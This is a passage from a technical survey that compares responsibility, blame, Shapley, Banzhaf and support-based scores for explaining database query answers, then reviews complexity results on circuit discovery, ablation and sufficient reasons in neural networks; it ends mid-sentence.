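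The responsibilities add up to 11/6 in the unanimous election and to 6 in the close one. The total can also be less than 1. When Alice's rock breaks the bottle before Bob's can reach it, only her throw is a cause, but whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw only if Bob does not throw. Alice therefore scores 1/2 and Bob 0, for a total of 1/2. The total is not fixed because the analyst calculates each score from a different hypothetical change to the facts.

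Responsibility also takes all the facts as known. For an agent who acted under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility. The analyst lists the situations s that the agent considered possible before acting, gives each a probability, and computes

blame = Σ Pr(s) × (responsibility of the action in s),

ignoring situations in which the outcome had already happened. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, yet all ten have blame 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may have responsibility 1 but little blame if the doctor did not know of the side effect. A court may care more about what the doctor should have known, and the analyst can then use those probabilities instead.

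### Four scores for one answer

Suppose a traveller asks whether it is possible to get from Bristol to Cherbourg, either directly or with one change. The database lists a direct flight (A), a train from Bristol to Poole (B) and a ferry from Poole to Cherbourg (C), all endogenous. The question is a union of conjunctive queries, which is true when at least one of several conjunctive queries is true. Its lineage is

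A ∨ (B ∧ C).

Deleting the train record makes the flight decisive, and deleting the flight record makes the train and the ferry each decisive. All three records therefore have responsibility 1/2, even though the flight is enough by itself and the train and ferry are useless without each other.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in the theory of cooperative games, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. A game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the earnings v(S) of every group S. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) treats the endogenous records as players. For a yes-or-no query, v(S) is 1 if S and the exogenous records together make the query true, and 0 otherwise. A record's Shapley value is the average change in v when that record is added, over all possible orders of adding the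 records one at a time. If the exogenous records alone make the query true, every player's Shapley value is 0.

| Order of arrival | Record that makes the query true |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

The flight makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The train and the ferry get 1/6 each.

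The Banzhaf value averages over subsets of the other records instead of orders. The flight makes a difference to three of the four subsets of {B, C}, all except {B, C} itself, so it scores 3/4. The train makes a difference only when the ferry is present and the flight absent, which gives 1/4. With n players, both scores have the form

Σ c(S) × (v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)),

where S runs over the sets of players without t. The weight c(S) is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! for the Shapley value and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for the Banzhaf value.

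The Banzhaf value is also a difference between two probabilities. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the other records to decide whether to keep it. The journey is then possible with probability 1 when the flight is present and 1/4 when it is absent, a difference of 3/4. Livshits and colleagues prove that this difference, which earlier work had proposed under the name "causal effect", always equals the Banzhaf value.

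*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) proposes a family of scores, called weighted sums of minimal supports, that needs neither orders nor subsets. A record's score is the sum of the weights of the minimal supports that contain it, where a support's weight w depends on its size. If the weight is one over the size, the flight gets 1 from {A}, and the train and the ferry each get 1/2 from {B, C}.

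| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Sum of 1/size | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Only two of these totals have a general meaning. Shapley values add up to 1 for any answer that depends on the endogenous records. If all records are endogenous, the sums of 1/size add up to the number of minimal supports, because each support contributes exactly 1 to the total.

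### What the rankings favour

Bienvenu and colleagues set two requirements for a good score. All else being equal, a record should score higher if its minimal supports are smaller, and also if it has more of them. Responsibility meets neither requirement. It does not distinguish the flight from the train. If the minimal supports are {a, b}, {c, d} and {c, e}, it also gives a and c the same score of 1/2, although c belongs to two supports and a to only one. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the sum of 1/size all meet both requirements.

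These scores can disagree when all else is not equal. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) gives an example from a recipe database, in which three minimal supports show that a dish is fish-based. One consists of two records, f1 and f2. The other two have three records each and share the record f3. The Shapley value ranks f1 above f3 (0.243 to 0.210), while the sum of 1/size ranks f3 above f1 (2/3 to 1/2). In this example, belonging to the smaller support adds more to a record's Shapley value than belonging to both larger ones, and the reverse is true for the sum.

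In the support-based family, analysts can choose how to balance the number of supports a record belongs to against the size of those supports. If each support's weight is one divided by its size, a record in three supports of size two scores 3/2, more than the 1 scored by a record that is sufficient alone. This cannot happen under the Shapley value, which always gives a sufficient record the highest score. In a database of n records, giving each support of size k a weight of 2⁻ᵏⁿ ranks the record with the smallest support first, however many supports the others have. Adding 1 to that weight ranks the record with the most supports first, however large those supports are.

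The Shapley value also depends on how supports overlap. Suppose record A belongs to two supports of three records each, which also share another record. Record B belongs to a support of three and a support of four that have nothing else in common. A score based only on the sizes of the supports gives A 2/3 and B 7/12, yet both have a Shapley value of about 0.188. The overlap removes A's advantage because both its supports fail whenever the other shared record is missing. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to prefer a score that takes such interactions into account over one that ignores them, but they find the simpler score easier to explain.

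### Counting subsets and sampling orders

To compute the Shapley value of a record t exactly, an algorithm must count, for each k, the sets of k other records that make the query true with t present and those that do so without t. For some queries it can get these numbers without listing the sets. The train-and-ferry query R(x, y), S(y, z) is one of them, because the port y appears in both tables, so the database splits into separate ports. In the earlier example, Poole has three trains and one ferry, and 9 of the 16 subsets of these records contain no connection. Hull has one train and two ferries, and 5 of its 8 subsets contain no connection. Multiplying 9 by 5 shows that 45 of the whole database's 128 subsets contain no connection. The algorithm keeps separate counts for each subset size and combines them in the same way.

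| Record | Responsibility | Shapley value | Sum of 1/size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole–Cherbourg ferry | 1/2 | 0.360 | 3/2 |
| York–Hull train | 1/2 | 0.276 | 1 |
| Each ferry from Hull | 1/3 | 0.093 | 1/2 |
| Each train to Poole | 1/4 | 0.060 | 1/2 |

In this example, the two records have equal responsibility but different Shapley values, because three trains meet the Poole ferry and only two ferries meet the Hull train.

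Splitting the database into separate parts works for every hierarchical query. A yes-or-no query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the set of tables that contain one and the set that contain the other are nested or disjoint. The smallest query that breaks this rule is R(x), S(x, y), T(y), which could check whether any train runs from a staffed station to an open port. One station can serve several ports and one port several stations, so the database does not split into separate parts. Livshits and colleagues prove that, for conjunctive queries without self-joins, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time if the query is hierarchical and is otherwise complete for the class FP^#P. This class includes counting the solutions of a logical formula, and a polynomial-time algorithm for such counting would also solve every NP and Σ₂ problem. The same dichotomy holds for the Banzhaf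 value.

Responsibility is easier to compute than the Shapley value for some of these queries. For example, the tables R(x), S(x, y), T(y) are already in a linear order, so a minimum cut gives every responsibility in polynomial time. The Shapley value is never easier to compute than responsibility for queries without self-joins, because responsibility is hard only for queries with a triad, and no hierarchical query has one. In a triad, the first two tables share a variable that the third lacks, and the last two share a variable that the first lacks. Those two variables break the hierarchy rule.

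Bienvenu and Figueira (2026), in *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, point out that all known proofs that Shapley values are hard to compute for unions of conjunctive queries rely on exogenous records. Nobody knows whether the computation stays hard for any conjunctive query when every record is endogenous.

Approximate Shapley values are much easier to compute. An algorithm repeatedly draws a random order of the records, adds those that come before t, and checks whether adding t then turns the query from false to true. The fraction of orders in which it does estimates the Shapley value. By a standard bound, about 18,400 orders put the estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, however large the database is. The procedure only requires a way to run the query on chosen subsets of the records, so it works without lineage or a limit on the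 size of minimal supports.

For conjunctive queries, Livshits and colleagues can also bound the error relative to the score, which matters because an error of 0.01 is useless when a record's true score is 0.0001. If the query mentions m tables, any record that is a cause belongs to a minimal support of at most m records. In a random ordering of n records, the chance that only the other members of this support come before it is at least about 1/nᵐ. Its score is at least this large, so polynomially many samples are enough to estimate even the smallest nonzero score.

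Sampling does not give the same guarantee for the Banzhaf value. Suppose each of 31 records is sufficient alone. Each then has a Shapley value of 1/31, but its Banzhaf value is the chance that all 30 other records are removed when a coin toss decides whether to keep each one, which is about one in a billion. Sampling random subsets would almost certainly give an estimate of 0. Livshits and colleagues leave open whether another method could do better.

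Support-based sums take polynomial time to compute for every union of conjunctive queries, hierarchical or not. A minimal support has at most as many records as the longest query in the union has tables, so an algorithm can find all the minimal supports by checking every set of records up to that size. Bienvenu and colleagues also show how to get the counts with ordinary SQL counting queries.

The algorithm has to count minimal supports, even though counting matches would sometimes be quicker. Suppose a query asks for three connecting flights and allows repeats. Six airports each have a sightseeing flight that returns to the same airport, and each of these flights satisfies the query alone because a passenger can take it three times. Each of the six airports also has a flight to airport b, and one more flight goes from b to c. Counting matches, with each weighted by one over the number of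 different flights in it, gives the flight from b to c a score of 2 and each sightseeing flight 11/6. Yet the flight from b to c is not a cause, because every match that uses it contains a sightseeing flight that satisfies the query alone.

Support-based sums become hard to compute when minimal supports can be large. If a query asks whether a path of any length connects two nodes, its minimal supports are the paths that never visit a node twice, and counting those is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. If the network has no cycles, an algorithm can count the paths in polynomial time by computing the number of paths to each node as the sum of the numbers for the nodes that lead directly to it.

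The Shapley value can also be applied to other games, some of which are even harder to compute. In one that Bienvenu and colleagues consider, v(S) is the resilience of the query on S, the smallest number of deletions that makes it false. In the Cherbourg example this gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the same as the sum of 1/size. The scores add up to the resilience of the whole database, so an algorithm that approximated them could also approximate the resilience. For the query R(x), S(x, y), R(y), computing the resilience means finding the size of a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard even to approximate within a factor of 1.36.

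### Whether the axioms select one score

Shapley justified the value with a theorem. Only one way of dividing the earnings of every game satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Symmetry:* players who always make the same difference get the same share.
- *Null player:* a player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- *Linearity:* if a game's earnings are the sum of the earnings in two other games, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in those games.
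- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to the earnings of the whole group.

The Cherbourg example shows how the axioms fix the scores. Let u(A) be the game that pays 1 when the flight is present, u(BC) the game that pays 1 when both the train and the ferry are, and u(ABC) the game that needs all three records. The query's game is

u(A) + u(BC) − u(ABC),

where the last term stops the full database from counting twice. Symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom divide each of these simple games equally among the records it needs. By linearity, the flight gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the train gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

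Bienvenu and colleagues accept all this for games but deny that it settles the matter for yes-or-no queries. They object mainly to linearity. The sum u(A) + u(BC) equals 2 when all three records are present, and no yes-or-no query has the answer 2, so the axiom covers games that correspond to no such query. They also question efficiency, because fixing the total at 1 means that any new cause changes the scores of the old ones. If the database gains another train from Bristol and a ferry that connects with it at a different port, the flight is as useful as before and its sum of 1/size stays at 1, but its Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 8/15.

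That sum is the Shapley value of the game u(A) + u(BC), which counts the minimal supports present. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every score in their family is the Shapley value of some game. Shapley's theorem therefore selects one score only after someone has chosen the game, and the axioms do not determine which game to choose.

A defender of the usual Shapley value can reply with an axiom called transfer, which Pradeep Dubey substituted for linearity in 1975 and which involves only yes-or-no games. It requires that a player's score for "p or q" plus the score for "p and q" equal the score for p plus the score for q. The Shapley value is again the only score that satisfies this axiom and the other three. Bienvenu and colleagues answer that transfer is not obviously desirable and that their own scores satisfy it anyway, but the second claim is wrong. Let p be "the flight is present"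 and q be "the train and the ferry are present". The flight's sum of 1/size is 1 for "p or q", 1/3 for "p and q", 1 for p and 0 for q. The two sides are therefore 4/3 and 1, and they differ for any positive weights. Transfer does distinguish the Shapley value from the support-based sums, but it is still disputed whether a score for explanations should satisfy transfer and have a fixed total.

Livshits and colleagues defend the Shapley value by its axioms and its wide use in other fields. Their defence is most convincing for queries whose answer is a number. In their example, a query adds up the citations of all papers by a group of authors and returns 40. Alice wrote two papers alone, with 20 citations between them. Cathy wrote one alone, with 12 citations, and another with Bob and David, with 8. The Shapley value gives Alice 20, Cathy 14⅔, and Bob and David 2⅔ each. Linearity and efficiency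 are natural here, because citations add up and the shares should total 40. The Banzhaf values are 20, 14, 2 and 2, which total only 38. (Livshits and colleagues print 1 for Bob and David, but each of them adds 8 citations in a quarter of the subsets.) Responsibility has no obvious way to take the numbers into account.

Bienvenu and colleagues call the Shapley and Banzhaf values "perfectly adequate and sensible" for yes-or-no queries, and do not expect anyone to find a single best score.

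### Queries with negation

All these scores become harder to define when a query contains "not", because a record can then help by being absent. Bienvenu and Figueira use a database with two fish stews, one of which also contains meat, and ask whether any recipe has fish but no meat. The answer is yes because of the meatless stew. But if a support is any set of records that makes the query true, the fish record from the other stew is also a support, since the query is true on that record alone.

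They propose two remedies. The analyst can treat absences as items, so that the only minimal support is "the first stew contains fish" together with "the first stew does not contain meat", and each gets 1/2 under the sum of 1/size. Alternatively, the analyst can score only the present records but check every "not" against the full database. The fish in the first stew then gets 1. Either way, the fish in the meaty stew gets nothing, and support-based sums still take polynomial time for every union of conjunctive queries with negation. Scoring absences can take a lot of computation in practice, because a table with several columns has far more possible records than actual ones.

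An older approach applies the Shapley value directly and allows negative contributions. It gives 5/6 to the fish in the first stew, 1/3 to the fish in the meaty stew, and −1/6 to the meat. These scores take into account what a record would do in other versions of the database, whereas Bienvenu and Figueira want scores only for records that help make the query true in the actual database.

Their definitions also make credit depend once again on how the query is written. In the earlier formula a ∧ (¬b ∨ c), b suppresses the outcome, c cancels b, and all three are present. Written as (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ c), the formula has the minimal support {a, c}, so c gets credit that it doesn't get under ordinary minimal supports. The equivalent formula (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ b ∧ c) has the minimal support {a, b, c}, so b gets a third of the credit even though it suppresses the outcome. Bienvenu and Figueira considered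 a definition that would avoid this by requiring a support to guarantee the outcome whatever the other records are. They rejected it partly because such supports can grow with the database, even for a short query.

### Contribution, fault and compensation

Suppose a travel company earns 1,000 dollars from the Cherbourg answer and wants to pay the three people who supplied the records. It could scale any of the scores to add up to 1,000.

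| Score used | Flight | Train | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Sum of 1/size | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Banzhaf value | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Shapley value | 667 | 167 | 167 |

The facts are the same in every row, and the theorems don't determine which row to use. The company has to choose based on what it wants to pay for, such as being sufficient alone or belonging to many routes.

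Suppliers may also change their listings in response to the rule. If the owner of the flight lists it again under a second flight number, each copy has a Shapley value of 5/12, and the owner's payment rises from 667 to 833 dollars. The company can prevent this by treating suppliers instead of records as the players, which returns the payment to 667 dollars, but it then has to know which supplier owns each record.

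The Shapley value does not measure fault. Suppose the flight no longer runs and its supplier forgot to delete the record. The flight still has the highest Shapley value, just as it would if the record were correct, because the score depends only on which records are present. The answer was also right, since the train and the ferry do reach Cherbourg. To judge the supplier, someone would need to know whether the record was false, what harm followed, and what the supplier should have known. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame covers part of the last question. They deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions of responsibility and blame, although they consider both necessary for moral judgements. Their example is President Truman, who was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether the bombing was morally reprehensible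 also depends on what else Truman could have done and what would have followed.

The choice of which records are endogenous can also change the payments. If the company regards the ferry timetable as public information and makes it exogenous, the lineage becomes A ∨ B, and the supplier of the train record receives 500 dollars instead of 167.

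## What has been proved about circuits and ablation sets in neural networks

Several of the database problems also arise in neural networks, with neurons or input features in place of records. Most of the proofs concern the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of network, whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Every layer of a transformer contains a block of this kind.

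### Four questions about neurons

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned the informal aims of circuit research into exact computational problems. Four of them resemble database problems. For a network and an input:

- A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that gives the network's output after the removal of all other neurons.
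- A *circuit ablation* is a set of neurons whose removal from the full network changes the output.
- A *necessary circuit* is a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.
- *Circuit robustness* concerns a set H of candidate neurons and a number k. The network is robust if removing any k or fewer neurons in H leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose an output neuron switches on when 2a + b + c is at least 2, and the neurons a, b and c all have activation 1. Leaving aside the output neuron, the minimal sufficient circuits are {a} and {b, c}, which correspond to minimal supports. Removing any one neuron leaves the output on, but removing a and b switches it off, so the smallest ablation set has two neurons. Its size corresponds to the resilience of a query. The set {a, b} is also a necessary circuit, because it contains a neuron from each minimal sufficient circuit. If only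 neurons in a set H may be removed, H corresponds to the endogenous records, and the network is robust to k removals exactly when the smallest ablation set inside H has more than k neurons.

A necessary circuit has to be chosen from neurons other than the output neuron, because the output neuron belongs to every sufficient circuit and would meet the definition alone. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share, which is a different set and is empty in this example. Their theorems use the definition in the list.

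In a monotone network, ablation sets and necessary circuits are the same. In any network, removing a necessary circuit changes the output because no sufficient circuit is left, but an ablation set may not be a necessary circuit if the network is not monotone. In the earlier formula a ∧ (¬b ∨ c), removing c changes the outcome, but {c} does not hit the support {a}. Checking whether a set is an ablation set takes one forward pass, while confirming that it is a necessary circuit may require going through every sufficient circuit.

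Each problem has a local version, about one input, and a global version, about all possible inputs. In the table, coNP and Π₂ contain the problems in NP and Σ₂, respectively, with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

| Question | Database counterpart | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | Support of at most k records | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
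| Is there an ablation set of at most k neurons? | Resilience at most k | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
| Is there a necessary circuit of at most k neurons? | Set of at most k records that hits every support | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
| Is the network robust to k removals? | Resilience above k | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ |

Counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Computing exact Shapley values for neurons would require counts of this kind.

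Simas (2026), *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows how far local and global answers can diverge for input features. A digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction. On all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, it takes 15. Simas could find the global answer because the classifier is a decision tree. Its leaves divide the possible images into regions with one prediction each, so comparing regions is enough. For classifiers in general, checking whether even one input is dispensable is coNP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues see the gap between local and global problems as part of the reason some circuits match a model on test data and fail elsewhere.

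### Hardness in shallow networks

The hardness proof for sufficient circuits encodes the clique problem in a network. The problem is to decide, given a list of people and the pairs who know each other, whether some k of them all know one another. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. The input neuron activates every person neuron. A pair neuron activates only if the neurons for both its people are active, and the output neuron activates if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among k people.

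For k = 3, the question is whether a sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons exists. Two of the eight are the input and output neurons and three are the active pairs, which leaves three for people. Three people form three pairs only if they all know one another. An algorithm that quickly found smallest sufficient circuits would therefore also quickly solve the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

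This network has only four layers, one input, one output and connections of weight 1, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks with small weights. Looking only for small circuits does not make it easy either, because theorists believe the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in k. Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for the other three problems.

The clique network is also monotone, since all its connections are positive, and its wiring provides a formula for the output. But its minimal supports grow with k, whereas a conjunctive query limits the size of each minimal support.

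A second construction proves that ablation sets are hard to find. It gives each person a suppressor neuron that keeps the person inactive, so the output is off. Removing k neurons can switch the output on only if they are the suppressors of k people who all know one another. The fast database search for small contingency sets has no equivalent here. That search has at most 27 branches for a query with three tables and a contingency set of three records, whereas testing every set of three neurons in a network of 10,000 takes about 167 billion forward passes.

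Under a standard conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an ablation set within a constant factor of the smallest size, whereas such an algorithm can find a database's resilience to within a factor of m. Adolfi and colleagues get comparable results for clamping, which fixes neurons at another chosen value, and for patching, which copies in activations from a different input, so the difficulty is not specific to setting neurons to zero.

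### Quasi-minimal circuits and small candidate sets

A less demanding question has a fast answer. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal from the circuit changes the output. The other neurons may or may not matter. Adolfi and colleagues find one by binary search:

1. Put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one after another. At the start the network gives its original output, and by the end it does not.
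2. Test the network without the first half. If the output is unchanged, look for a change in the second half of the order. Otherwise look in the first half.
3. Keep halving until two neighbouring steps remain, the first with the original output and the second with a different one. The neuron that separates them is the breaking point.

The search takes about 20 forward passes for a million neurons, and it works whether or not the network is monotone. It also finds an actual cause in the database sense. The neurons removed before the breaking point are a contingency set, because the output stays the same when they are removed and changes when the breaking-point neuron is removed too. But this set may be very large. If it contains half a million neurons, the search shows only that the breaking point's responsibility is at least about 1/500,000. The analyst also can't choose which neuron the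 search will find, so the method doesn't settle whether a particular neuron is a cause.

Many methods for finding circuits remove components one at a time and keep each removal that barely changes the output. These methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that they succeed because they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why the circuits often contain superfluous parts and vary with the settings.

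Robustness is easy to check when the candidate set H is small, because an algorithm can test every subset. Twenty candidates require about a million forward passes, regardless of how many other neurons the network has. This suits an analyst who already suspects that a few components back one another up. The global version also requires a small number of possible inputs, because the algorithm must test each subset on all of them. Ten binary input features give 1,024 possible inputs, which raises the total to about a billion passes.

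### What the theorems imply for trained transformers

These theorems concern the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest sufficient circuit in every multilayer perceptron. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are also relevant to the search for neuron-level circuits in language models, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons.

The theorems do not show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse, because their proofs use networks built to encode graph problems, and training may never produce networks like these. The results also describe how the work grows with the number of components, which researchers can keep small by choosing large components. With 100 attention heads, for example, there are only 161,700 sets of three to test.

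Training might produce structure that makes circuits easier to find. If many different circuits are each sufficient, a search is more likely to find one, although the analyst then has several competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence counts against such structure, because current methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. That is weak evidence, since a poor method would do the same on an easy problem.

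An analyst can efficiently translate the local problems that are NP-complete into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, and existing solvers handle many large cases of that problem well. No efficient translation of this kind exists for global sufficient circuits unless Σ₂ and NP are the same class.

### Components that cancel each other

The clique network is hard despite being monotone. Without monotonicity, even the simple procedure of removing items one at a time can go wrong. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, demonstrate this with a small circuit built from "exclusive or" (XOR), written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The circuit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

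- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output always equals x₂. A smaller circuit counts as faithful if it also gives x₂ on every input.

Removing v₆ is harmless. After that, removing any one of the other five nodes changes the output on some input, yet removing v₂ and v₃ together changes nothing. A search that removes one node at a time therefore stops at five nodes, although v₁ is enough by itself. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality for a faithful circuit:

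| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node makes it unfaithful | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node makes it unfaithful | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes makes it unfaithful | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} |

(Their own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but that set is locally minimal as well.)

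Single ablations can thus miss real causes, because removing a component changes nothing when others back it up. They can also make two components that cancel each other both look indispensable, because removing either one leaves the other's effect uncancelled. Here v₂ is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1, the same as v₁, even though the circuit still works when v₂ and v₃ are both removed.

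The example also shows that ablation sets can differ from necessary circuits. The smallest ablation set has one node, such as v₂. A necessary circuit must contain v₁ and at least one node from each of the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅, so it needs at least three nodes. In a monotone circuit with the same minimal supports, the smallest ablation set would also have three nodes.

### Making the test monotone

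Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotone if a faithful circuit stays faithful whenever components are added. They prove that under such a test, going through the components once and removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it gives a subset-minimal circuit. Without monotonicity, repeated passes guarantee only local minimality, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components.

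Whether a test is monotone depends partly on what happens to the removed components. Fixing them at zero does not guarantee monotonicity. The proposed alternative requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every combination of values that the removed components could take over a range of inputs. Restoring a component then cannot make a passing circuit fail, because the test already covered the value it brings back. The proof also assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs could be produced by some single input. This is a strong assumption because components that respond to the same input tend to vary together.

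Monotonicity also gives a way to find a smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a set of components that hits every faithful circuit, meaning it shares at least one component with each. Adolfi and colleagues call this a necessary circuit. Under monotonicity, circuits and blocking sets are dual, so a smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. The travel portal example shows the same duality. The BayTours answer has the minimal supports {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}, so its minimal blocking sets are {t1} and {t5, t6}. The smallest sets that hit both blocking sets are the original supports, {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}.

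The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues removes single components, then pairs, then larger sets, and records each set whose removal makes the model unfaithful. After each round, a solver computes a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set containing at least one component from every set recorded so far. If that hitting set is a faithful circuit, no smaller one exists. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and the search continues. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but solvers can often do it in practice.

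The algorithm relies on monotonicity because it treats one failed test as proof of a blocking set. In the XOR example, it would record each of v₁ to v₅ as a blocking set in the first round and return all five as the smallest circuit.

### Verified circuits in vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on image models using a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. They joined each model to a copy of the candidate circuit and had the verifier check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from an aircraft-taxiing task (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image, for the other datasets.

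In the first experiment, one search tested each removal on sample images, and the other accepted a removal only if the verifier proved the circuit faithful for all small changes to those images. Each search produced 100 circuits per dataset.

| Data | Mean size, sampling | Mean size, verified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Mean time, sampling | Mean time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
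| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were necessarily all robust, because the search rejected any removal that failed. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how little larger the verified circuits were. Verification was much slower, taking up to about 50 minutes for a circuit that sampling found in a fraction of a second.

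A second experiment varied the values of the removed components instead of the images. Of the circuits found by setting those components to zero, 38 to 58 per cent stayed faithful over the full range of values. With average activations in place of zeros, the figure was 33 to 63 per cent. A third experiment used blocking sets of up to three components to compute lower bounds on circuit size. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched the bound, which proves that they were as small as possible.

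Verifiers can now handle some networks with a million parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge for them. Large language models have billions.

### Minimal changes and sufficient reasons

Researchers from database theory have also applied these ideas to the input features of classifiers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers classifiers with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no decision. Two of its problems are to find the fewest features that must change to reverse the decision, and to find a smallest sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are.

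Suppose a bank gives an applicant 5 points for a good income, 3 for a steady job and 2 for savings, and approves a loan at 6 points. An applicant with all three has 10. Losing the income reverses the decision, so the minimum change is one feature. Income and job together guarantee approval with or without savings, and no single feature guarantees it, so a smallest sufficient reason has two features. The minimum change resembles resilience, except that it changes feature values instead of deleting records. A sufficient reason resembles a minimal support, but it must guarantee the decision for every setting of the other features.

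This points system is a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. Both problems are easy for a perceptron because an algorithm can rank the features by how much each contributes to the decision and take the largest contributors first, but this method doesn't work for networks with hidden layers.

| Problem | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
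| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting the inputs that get a "yes" | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues propose such results as a formal measure of how interpretable a kind of model is, though not as the definitive one. By this measure, multilayer perceptrons are less interpretable than decision trees. Trees and perceptrons can't be ranked against each other, because each is easier for one of the problems. The last row leaves out the fact that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer perceptrons.

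Depth also has some effect on difficulty. If a conjecture about complexity classes holds, finding the fewest changes is harder for networks of a certain class with 36 layers than for those with 6. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

### Responsibility scores for features

Bertossi applies the responsibility score to classifiers, using the example of John, an 18-year-old plumber whose loan application a bank's model rejects. If changing his age to 25 would reverse the decision, his age has responsibility 1. If a higher income would reverse it only together with a different address, his income has responsibility 1/2, with the address as its contingency set. The calculation needs only the model's decisions on altered applications, not access to its internals.

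Finding causes is already hard for neural networks, although it is easy for conjunctive queries. For any logical formula φ, one can build a classifier that computes φ ∧ w, where w is an extra feature whose current value is 0, so the output is 0. The value of w is an actual cause of this output exactly when some setting of the other features makes φ true, and deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues show that a multilayer perceptron can represent any such formula.

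Features with many values raise another problem. Perhaps only one age would get John the loan, while most incomes would do so at the new address. Bertossi describes a generalised score that takes this into account. For a decision labelled 1 and a contingency set Γ whose features have been given new values, the score of a feature is

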